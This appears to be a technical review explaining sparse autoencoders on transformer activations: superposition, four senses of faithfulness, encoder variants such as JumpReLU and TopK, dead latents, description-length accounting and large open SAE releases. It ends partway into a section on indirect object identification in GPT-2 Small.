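# Autoencoders on Transformer Activations: Compression and Faithfulness to the Model's Computation

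## Transformer activations, autoencoders and the meanings of faithfulness

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to approximately reproduce its input from an intermediate code. An encoder turns the input into the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Researchers have built autoencoders for speech and images since the 1980s, mostly to compress data. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, apply them to a language model's activations, the numbers it holds internally while it processes text. These numbers are very hard to read directly, and a code with a few recognisable parts would be easier. But the code would be of little use if its parts had nothing to do with how the model arrives at its output. Much of the argument about these autoencoders is therefore about faithfulness, a word that covers at least four different claims.

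### What a transformer layer does to a token's vector

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a part with the unhelpful name of multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each part computes an update that the model adds to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer like this (they leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation):

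h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus all the updates so far. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. It can be the residual stream at that point, or the output of the attention or MLP part.

Attention carries information from one token to another. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is scaled and passed through a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values by these weights, and one more matrix turns the result into an update. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb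 should be "does", not "do". To predict this, the model needs to know at the last word that the athlete is singular, and only attention can carry that information there from the second word.

The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length: MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Llama 3 and other newer models use a gated variant. The entries of the long middle vector are the MLP's neurons.

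After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy loss measures how good these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. KL divergence compares two next-token distributions, p and q. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Changing a model can leave its cross-entropy almost the same, because gains on some tokens offset losses on others, even when the KL divergence from the original model is large.

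### Why single neurons are hard to read

The MLP's neurons seem like the obvious place to start interpreting a transformer's activations. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation, and researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis because no operation singles out its coordinates. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices on either side without changing what the model does.

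Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things. One neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to this definition. They call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its value affects the model's behaviour with respect to both.

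Superposition is the usual explanation. A feature is any property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", whether or not anybody has found it. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Overlap causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up other features whose directions overlap with it. But if each feature is rare, overlapping features are seldom present together, so the interference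 seldom matters.

Shi and colleagues work this out for two features stored in a single number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. So a feature can score poorly on a linear test even when the network stores it and a nonlinear decoder can easily recover it.

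None of this shows that polysemantic neurons in real models come from superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a 45-degree rotation will also produce them. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating the features makes each neuron respond to both, although the features are still at right angles and rotating them back gives each neuron a single feature again. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with nonlinear representations and compositional ones that involve no features. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

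Recent work also disputes how unreadable neurons are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that can produce a behaviour by themselves, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked components by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and ablated the rest. (Ablating a component means switching it off by setting it to zero or, as here, to its average value.) About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, on a par with circuits built from sparse autoencoder units. Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons because those used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. That choice alone makes circuits about a hundred times larger.

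Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped propose superposition, went further in an October 2026 essay, arguing that observers had mostly failed to spot what a neuron's triggers have in common. On his reading, a well-known image-model neuron that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to V-shaped contours. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and, as thezvi warns, are not directly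 comparable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and Cammarata himself describes the audit as preliminary. "One main job, often with offshoots" is indeed a generous category. Still, the audit and the circuit result together weaken the case that MLP neurons are hopeless to interpret. The audit doesn't help with the residual stream, which has no neurons to read and is one of the usual places to train an autoencoder.

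### Two senses of a compact code

The encoder maps an activation h to a code z = E(h), and the decoder maps the code to a reconstruction ĥ = D(z). Training minimises the reconstruction loss, usually the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² averaged over many activations. People often report the result as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always outputting the mean activation. If the code is as wide as the activation and has no other restriction, perfect copying is trivial and uninformative. The code therefore has to be compact, a term used in two senses.

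Some autoencoders have a bottleneck, meaning that the code has fewer entries than the activation. Their simplest relative is principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and keeps the top few. A linear autoencoder with m code entries learns the same m-dimensional subspace as the top m principal components. However, its individual entries are arbitrary, because the loss stays the same if the code is rotated and the decoder reverses the rotation. Principal component analysis removes this ambiguity by requiring the directions to be perpendicular and ranking them by variance, but there is no particular reason to expect a model's features to follow that rule.

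The other approach, used by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is to make the code wider than the activation but keep nearly all of it at zero. Each entry of the code is called a latent, and each latent has one direction in activation space. The set of directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant. For example, suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and its code has 32,768 latents, of which 50 are active. At 16 bits per number, the activation takes 65,536 bits. The code needs 15 bits to identify each active latent and 16 for its value, or about 1,550 bits in all. The code is eight times as wide as the activation but takes far fewer bits to store, though the reconstruction is not exact. How most latents are kept at zero depends on the training objective.

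Interpretability researchers chose sparse codes largely because of superposition. If a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, a bottleneck has too few entries to list them, while a wide dictionary has room for them. Sparsity also fits the superposition hypothesis's assumption that only a few features are present on any one token. It helps distinguish between codes that differ only by a rotation, because rotating a sparse code generally fills it with nonzero entries. Sparse codes are also easier to inspect, since a person can look at 50 active latents one by one but can't usefully do the same with several thousand numbers that are never zero.

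Barez and colleagues trace the approach to neuroscience in the 1990s, when Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. The older methods searched for the best code for each input separately, which is too slow for the volume of activations in a language model. An SAE's encoder instead predicts the code in a single pass.

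This choice assumes that features are single directions that add up. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples in which a model spreads a feature over several interacting subspaces or represents it nonlinearly. An SAE trained on such activations can still only produce a list of single directions. Interpretable latents also do not prove superposition, since dictionary learning can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that they match the model's own features, although this needs to be tested.

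### Four claims and how they come apart

Researchers make four claims about such codes, given here in rising order of strength.

1. Reconstruction: the decoder's output is close to the original activation. Explained variance measures this without running the rest of the model.
2. Preserved behaviour: if one puts the reconstruction in place of the activation and lets the model run on, its output stays nearly the same. Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence measure the change.
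3. Causal effect: changing a latent changes the output in the way its description would suggest.
4. Mechanism: the latents, and the connections between them, match the intermediate steps by which the model produces its output.

Tests of causal effect use ablation, activation patching and steering. In activation patching, researchers record all or part of an activation while the model processes one text, copy it into the model's run on another text, and check whether the output moves towards the output for the first text. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation during a run to shift the output in a particular way.

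A toy model shows how much the claims differ. Suppose the model reads the start of a sentence and holds three numbers, s, u and v, at the last token. The first, s, is +10 or −10 and records something that no later layer uses. Both u and v are 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and each is written by a different attention head. Later layers produce a plural verb if u or v is above 0.75, and a singular verb otherwise. Each number takes its two values equally often, and s is independent of u and v.

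The variance of s is 100, and that of u and v is 0.25 each. A code that keeps only s therefore has an explained variance of 100/100.5, or 0.995, and principal component analysis with one component would produce this code. The decoder fills in the average, 0.5, for u and v. Neither is above 0.75, so every verb comes out singular, and the behaviour is lost even though the reconstruction is excellent by the usual score. A code that keeps only z, the average of u and v, has an explained variance of 0.005 but gets every verb right. The order of strength is therefore not strict, because a code can pass on behaviour and fail on reconstruction.

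When the code keeps both s and z, the reconstruction is exact and the model's behaviour is unchanged. Setting z to zero turns plural verbs into singular ones, as the description of z suggests it should, and changing s does nothing. The model has two plural signals, u and v, but these results suggest that it has only one and that the verb depends on it. Switching off the head that writes u, on a sentence with a plural subject, shows the error. The original model still has v = 1 and produces a plural verb. With the autoencoder in place, z is 0.5, the decoder returns 0.5 for both u and v, and the verb comes out singular. The one-signal account of the mechanism is therefore wrong, even though reconstruction, preserved behaviour and a causal effect all hold on ordinary text.

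"Faithfulness" can refer to different claims. Arora and colleagues follow earlier work on circuits and define it as a ratio. They measure how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, first with only the circuit intact and then in the full model. They subtract the value with everything ablated from both measurements, then divide the first result by the second. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, which is a claim about behaviour. They also report completeness, the same ratio when the circuit is ablated and the rest is intact, which should be 0. Using both ratios can reveal duplicate mechanisms. In the toy model, a circuit that contains only the head that writes u has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because v is sufficient without it.

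Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels. Their scale starts from features, while the four claims start from a code, so the two only partly match.

| Level | What has to hold | Nearest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a guess made without it | None |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated tolerance | None |
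| L3, identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | None |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same on the reconstruction | Preserved behaviour |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Causal effect |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural counterfactuals that nobody fitted it to | Mechanism |

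Reconstruction, which concerns the activation as a whole, has no level of its own. The toy code that kept only s shows that a code can score highly on reconstruction and still lose a feature that was recoverable from the activation. Identification is missing from the four claims. It is a demanding requirement because a rotated linear code reconstructs just as well as the unrotated one but with different directions. L5 also requires more than a change in the output, since the change must occur by the route that the explanation names.

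Shi and colleagues say that their levels do not form a chain of logical implications. Feature values can be recoverable while the directions remain undetermined (L2 without L3), and a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation (L4 without L6), as the toy code with s and z does. Their wording of L6 makes the claim about mechanism testable, because it requires predictions about situations outside the fitting data, such as a run with one attention head switched off. An account can pass some of these tests and fail others, so evidence for a mechanism covers only the interventions researchers have tried.

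## How a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

Testing any of the four claims requires a trained code, and the training choices affect how the code does on each test. Most current SAEs modify one simple design, which has one matrix for encoding and another for decoding. For an activation h of d numbers and a dictionary of m latents, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

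The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a constant vector that the decoder adds back at the end. It then takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row of W_enc and adds that latent's bias, which gives the latent's pre-activation. Applying ReLU to the pre-activations gives the code z. Each latent's direction is its column of W_dec.

Nothing in these formulas keeps most latents at zero. The training loss has to do that:

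L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets its weight against the reconstruction error. The norm falls with every small decrease in a value, so gradient descent, which lowers the loss by many small adjustments, can reduce it. The number of active latents would be a more direct penalty, but it stays the same when a value moves from 2.0 to 1.9, so it gives gradient descent no guidance. However, halving every value and doubling the length of every direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), follow earlier work and fix the length of each direction at one.

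Researchers judge the result by two numbers, both computed over a sample of N activations h₁, …, h_N with mean h̄:

L0 = (1/N) Σₙ (number of latents above zero in the code of hₙ)

explained variance = 1 − Σₙ‖hₙ − ĥₙ‖² / Σₙ‖hₙ − h̄‖²

Some papers report only the fraction on the right and call it normalised mean squared error or the fraction of variance unexplained. A larger λ lowers L0 and usually lowers explained variance too, so a fair comparison of two designs needs the same dictionary size and L0.

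### Shrinkage and the encoders that avoid it

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). All biases are zero, and each encoder row equals its latent's direction. The pre-activations are then 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. All are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the decoder returns 1.2(1, 0) + 1.6(0, 1) + 2.0(0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation. This happens because the third direction overlaps with the other two. The first two latents already reconstruct the activation, and the third adds it again. Keeping only the largest latent, at 2.0, gives exactly (1.2, 1.6).

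An L1 penalty favours using the third latent alone. The first two latents can also rebuild the activation exactly, with values 1.2 and 1.6, but these sum to 2.8, against 2.0 for the third latent. However, the penalty also lowers the third latent's value. With λ = 0.4 and only that latent active at value z, the loss is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1.8. This gives a reconstruction of (1.08, 1.44) and a loss of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the exact reconstruction at z = 2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. For a single active latent, it subtracts λ/2 regardless of the value's size. Here, a value of 2.0 shrinks by a tenth, a value of 0.4 shrinks by half, and anything below 0.2 is set to zero.

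Shrinkage barely lowers explained variance. If every activation were reconstructed at 90% of its length, and the mean activation were zero, explained variance would still be 0.99. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the lengths of reconstructions with the lengths unbiased reconstructions would have, and found that it grew with λ. Scaling the code's values back up after training doesn't fully correct the bias, because the penalty also pushes the encoder and decoder towards worse directions during training.

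A gated encoder separates the choice of latents from the estimate of their values. It computes two pre-activations for each latent. The latent is active if its gate pre-activation is above zero, and the other pre-activation, after a ReLU, supplies the value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate pre-activations, so it can switch latents off without pulling the values down. Because the gate is either on or off, it passes back no gradient, and the main reconstruction error cannot train it. The loss therefore includes the error of a second reconstruction, which a frozen copy of the decoder makes from the positive gate pre-activations.

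Running the decoder twice makes each training step take 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries to keep the comparison fair. On a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the gated SAEs still did better at any given L0, and they typically needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. In a blind comparison, human raters found latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

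In the version they recommend, each latent's two encoder rows point in the same direction, which makes the gated encoder equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such an encoder directly in *Jumping Ahead*. Its activation function, JumpReLU, returns a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds the latent's threshold θ and returns zero otherwise. With thresholds of 1.7, 1.7 and 1.9 in the example above, the encoder correctly encodes (1.2, 1.6) as (0, 0, 2.0). An ordinary ReLU encoder with negative biases of the same size would also set the first two latents to zero, but it would reduce the third from 2.0 to 0.1.

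JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents, so the penalty is the same for a value of 2.0 as for 1.8 and causes no shrinkage. The thresholds are difficult to learn because moving one slightly changes nothing for almost every activation, so the gradient is zero. But the loss averaged over many activations varies smoothly with the threshold θ. Raising θ switches the latent off wherever its pre-activation was only just above θ, and each time this adds some reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by λ. Training estimates the balance between these two changes from activations whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ, and moves θ accordingly. For a latent that is active alone, dropping a value z adds z² to the error, so the two changes cancel when z = √λ. With λ = 0.4, that is about 0.63, well below the 2.0 in the example.

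On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at every L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Each training step also took less compute than with either. However, researchers cannot set L0 directly and have to find the right λ by trial. JumpReLU also produces more latents than gated training that are active on over 10% of tokens. These tend to be harder to interpret, although they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems with two penalties. The first was on the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target. The second was on very frequent latents, and it eliminated all those active on over 10% of tokens.

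TopK removes the sparsity penalty. The encoder computes the pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the method for images, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applied it to large language models. Gao and colleagues found that TopK beat ReLU by a margin that grew with dictionary size, and performed about as well as gated SAEs. TopK requires a partial sort of the pre-activations for every token, and it uses the same number of latents for each token regardless of how much there is to encode.

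All these encoders can also select the wrong latents when directions overlap, as the toy dictionary shows. The activation (3, 1) is three times the first direction plus once the second. But its pre-activations are 3, 1 and 2.6, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the first and third latents and returns (4.56, 2.08). A slower method that subtracted the first latent's contribution before looking for the next would have found the right pair. Makhzani and Frey proved that picking the k largest dot products finds the right latents if kμ ≤ z_k/(2z₁), where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions and z₁ and z_k are the largest and smallest true values. With 50 equally strong latents this requires μ ≤ 0.01, while even two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. Because the condition covers the worst case, selection often works even when the condition isn't met, but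 there is no guarantee at the sizes people use. Training the encoder rows separately from the directions helps somewhat.

BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n activations, so a token can use more or fewer than k latents. In the paper's test, some activations used one latent and others more than 80. The lowest counts came mostly from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Selecting across the batch makes a token's code depend on the other activations in it. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann et al. replace the selection with one threshold for all latents, estimated as the average of the smallest value kept in each batch, which makes the encoder a JumpReLU encoder with a shared threshold.

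BatchTopK explained more variance than TopK and JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, however, JumpReLU reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions except at the lowest L0, 16, even though they explained less variance. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find BatchTopK latents as interpretable as those of the other two methods. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

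Each of these papers reports that its own design performs at least as well as the alternatives, but they tested on different models and at different sizes, so the ranking is not very reliable. The gain from removing shrinkage is better established than any of the later differences. McDougall and colleagues, several of whom worked on the gated and JumpReLU designs, wrote in 2025 that they were less excited about research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs.

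### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the nested Russian dolls, changes the dictionary's training and can use any of the encoders above. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m and trains the SAE so that each prefix of the dictionary can rebuild the activation without the rest. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents as

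ĥ^(mᵢ) = D_(1…mᵢ) z_(1…mᵢ) + b

where D holds the directions and b is the usual constant. The loss then combines the errors of all these reconstructions. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

The early latents are used in every reconstruction, and the smallest prefix contains only these latents. If it has no room for a latent about dogs, it has to represent dogs through a broader latent, such as one for animals, so the broader latent must be active on dogs too. In an ordinary SAE, a dog latent can activate in place of the animal latent, leaving the animal latent inactive on dogs. This failure is called absorption.

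The additional reconstructions take extra computation, and we should expect some loss of accuracy at a given L0 because training no longer optimises the full dictionary's error alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs achieve the best or nearly the best results on tasks such as removing a chosen concept, and that their results hold up as the dictionary grows. But it notes that the same useful latents are not guaranteed to reappear in another training run or at another L0. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page is more positive, saying that Matryoshka training, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, helps SAEs "resolve flaws".

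### Dead latents

Many latents in a large SAE stop activating during training and never start again. A latent that is always zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error produces no gradient to update its weights. Makhzani and Frey described the problem on images of handwritten digits. When k, the number of latents kept active for each input, is small from the start, a few latents each capture a group of examples, are selected again and improve further, while the others are never selected and so don't improve. To prevent this, they started at k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

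Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments. They also cite an SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

Earlier work periodically restarted dead latents with new weights. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each encoder row to its latent's direction and added a small loss term that only dead latents can reduce. The term measures how well the dead latents with the highest pre-activations (usually 512 of them) can reconstruct the error left by the live latents. This gives the dead latents a gradient again and trains them to represent what the live latents miss. In Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead. JumpReLU SAEs don't need this term, though Gemma Scope 2 uses the same initialization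 and gradually raises the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 steps.

### Measuring the code in bits

L0 is a convenient but incomplete measure of compactness because it ignores the size of the dictionary. Counting bits accounts for both the number of active latents and the dictionary size. Suppose an activation has 2,304 numbers and an SAE codes it with 160 of 73,728 latents. There are "73,728 choose 160" possible sets of active latents, and identifying one takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 1,640 bits. (Listing the latents one at a time would take 17 bits each, or 2,720 in total. Identifying the set takes fewer bits because the order doesn't matter.) With 8 bits for each latent's value, the total is about 2,920 bits. The raw activation at 16 bits per number takes 36,864 bits, more than twelve times as many, but the SAE's code only approximates it.

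The receiver also needs the decoder, whose directions here contain about 170 million numbers, or 2.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. Each encoded activation saves about 34,000 bits, so the total savings exceed the decoder's size after about 80,000 tokens, far fewer than the billions used to train SAEs.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn this accounting into a way of choosing between SAEs. They treat an SAE as a means of sending activations to somebody else, and its description length is the number of bits in the codes plus the number in the decoder. The minimum description length principle says to take the shortest description that keeps the error below a chosen limit. For many activations the codes dominate, and with B bits per value and D latents in the dictionary, one activation takes at most about

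L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A wider dictionary generally allows a lower L0, but identifying each active latent then takes more bits, so an intermediate size is best. Optimising for sparsity alone favours ever wider dictionaries, up to one with a separate latent for every activation in the data, which has an L0 of 1 but explains nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that an open SAE on GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, takes 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value (B = 7). Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but this figure seems to be a mistake. Naming one such latent takes about 1,999 bits, and they multiplied this by 7 where their formula adds 7. The correct total is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405 but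 by a much smaller margin.

They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, but this makes a large difference. According to rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed for a given error, an ideal code that explains 93% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits per number, however the numbers are distributed. For a GPT-2 activation, that is about 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's 1,405. Practical codes need somewhat more bits than the ideal, and a tighter count would lower the SAE's total too. Still, most of the saving over the raw activation comes from accepting some error, and a code could achieve it without interpretable parts.

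Ayonrinde and colleagues require a code to have what they call independent additivity, as well as being short. This means that one can understand each latent separately and that the explanation of the whole is the sum of the explanations of the parts. A zip file is short but lacks this property, because no part of it means anything without the rest. An SAE's linear decoder satisfies the requirement at least in the sense that each active latent adds its own vector whatever else is active.

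Their experiment used images of handwritten digits rather than language-model activations. They trained SAEs of various widths to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments, and wide ones with a low L0 learned roughly whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description length was between these extremes, and its latents represented pen strokes that several digits share. Description length also gives a criterion for splitting, where a wider dictionary uses several latents to represent what one latent represented before. Suppose two features are each present 10% of the time, independently. Adding a third latent for when both are present lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. The third latent shortens the description only if the two features occur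 together much more often than chance.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to measure compression in the model itself. They compute each latent's share pᵢ of the code's total activity over a dataset and take F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). If 100 latents have equal shares and the rest have none, F is 100. They interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to hold its features without interference, so F divided by the actual number of neurons measures superposition. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. In a real model it depends on the dictionary, and an SAE that spreads one feature over several latents will raise F. Treating an entropy as a number of neurons is also an interpretation, since the theorem they rely on is about message length.

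A short description doesn't establish that the model computes with the parts the code describes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) extends the description-length principle by also requiring an explanation to be faithful to the original computation, not just reproduce its output.

### From one very wide dictionary to many open ones

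In 2024 the main question about SAEs was whether they would work on the largest models. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream about five-sixths of the way through the model. Reconstruction improved smoothly as the number of latents (m) increased, but training compute grew quickly. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as m^0.65, so an SAE with ten times as many latents needs about four and a half times as many tokens, and each token takes more computation. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error with the same number of active latents (k).

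Gao and colleagues' curves fit much better with a constant error term. In the fit for GPT-4 against training compute, this term is 0.09, which would cap explained variance at 91% regardless of compute. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or some other structure that sparse sums of directions capture poorly. The cap is extrapolated from one model and one training method, but it suggests that wider dictionaries alone won't make the code exact.

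Open releases have since focused on covering more layers and models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December, with SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Its SAEs are for the base models, before instruction tuning. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the instruction-tuned versions of three smaller Qwen3 models and uses public training text, which makes it easier to reproduce.

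| SAEs | Where in the model | Latents per dictionary | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | Residual stream, one layer | 16 million | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, every layer | 16,000 to 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, every layer; for the 8B model only the residual stream of layers 0–8 | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |

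The "millions" in the title of He and colleagues' paper is a total across many fairly small dictionaries. Researchers can use these to compare layers or follow a computation through the model, which they could not do with the single GPT-4 dictionary. But each dictionary describes its layer in less detail than one with millions of latents might.

More latents did not always help. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that a dictionary of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than one of 16,000 at the same L0. The larger dictionary's explained variance was also unusually low at layer 2. The researchers suspect that the additional latents split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces.

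## Autoencoders trained for one task or domain

Widening a dictionary is one way to cover more of what a model represents, and changing its training text is another. Training minimises the loss averaged over all tokens, so a latent's contribution depends on how often it helps as well as how much it helps each time. Suppose one latent would lower the squared error by 1 on one token in 100, and another, for a rare disease, would lower it by 4 on one token in 100,000. The first lowers the average error by 0.01 and the second by 0.00004, so if there is room for only one, training favours the first by a factor of 250. The sparsity penalty doesn't offset this, because it applies to a latent only on tokens where that latent is active.

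In medical text, the disease might come up on one token in 200, while the common property stays as frequent as before. The disease latent would then lower the average error by 0.02, twice as much as the latent for the common property.

Even very wide general dictionaries miss some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them (cited in O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*). Anthropic estimated that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens may require a dictionary of a billion latents (cited in Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024, *Decoding Dark Matter*). A dictionary for one narrow use can be far smaller. The example SAE in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained on a text classifier's activations, has 6,144 latents,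 of which 8 are active on any token.

However, there is usually less text from a single task or domain, and its examples resemble one another. Some latents may therefore fit incidental features of the sample, such as the layout of a questionnaire, and be useless on other text about the same subject.

### A controlled comparison on one task

It is hard to tell whether a specialised dictionary is better, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to check it against. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) got around this by using indirect object identification, a task whose mechanism researchers already largely understood. GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name occurs twice, is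 the subject. The sentences vary in whether the indirect object comes first or second.

Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads in 2023. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others pass its identity and position to the last token, where "name mover" heads use this information to copy the other name to the output. On Makelov and colleagues' test sentences, GPT-2 Small predicts the right name about 91% of the time.

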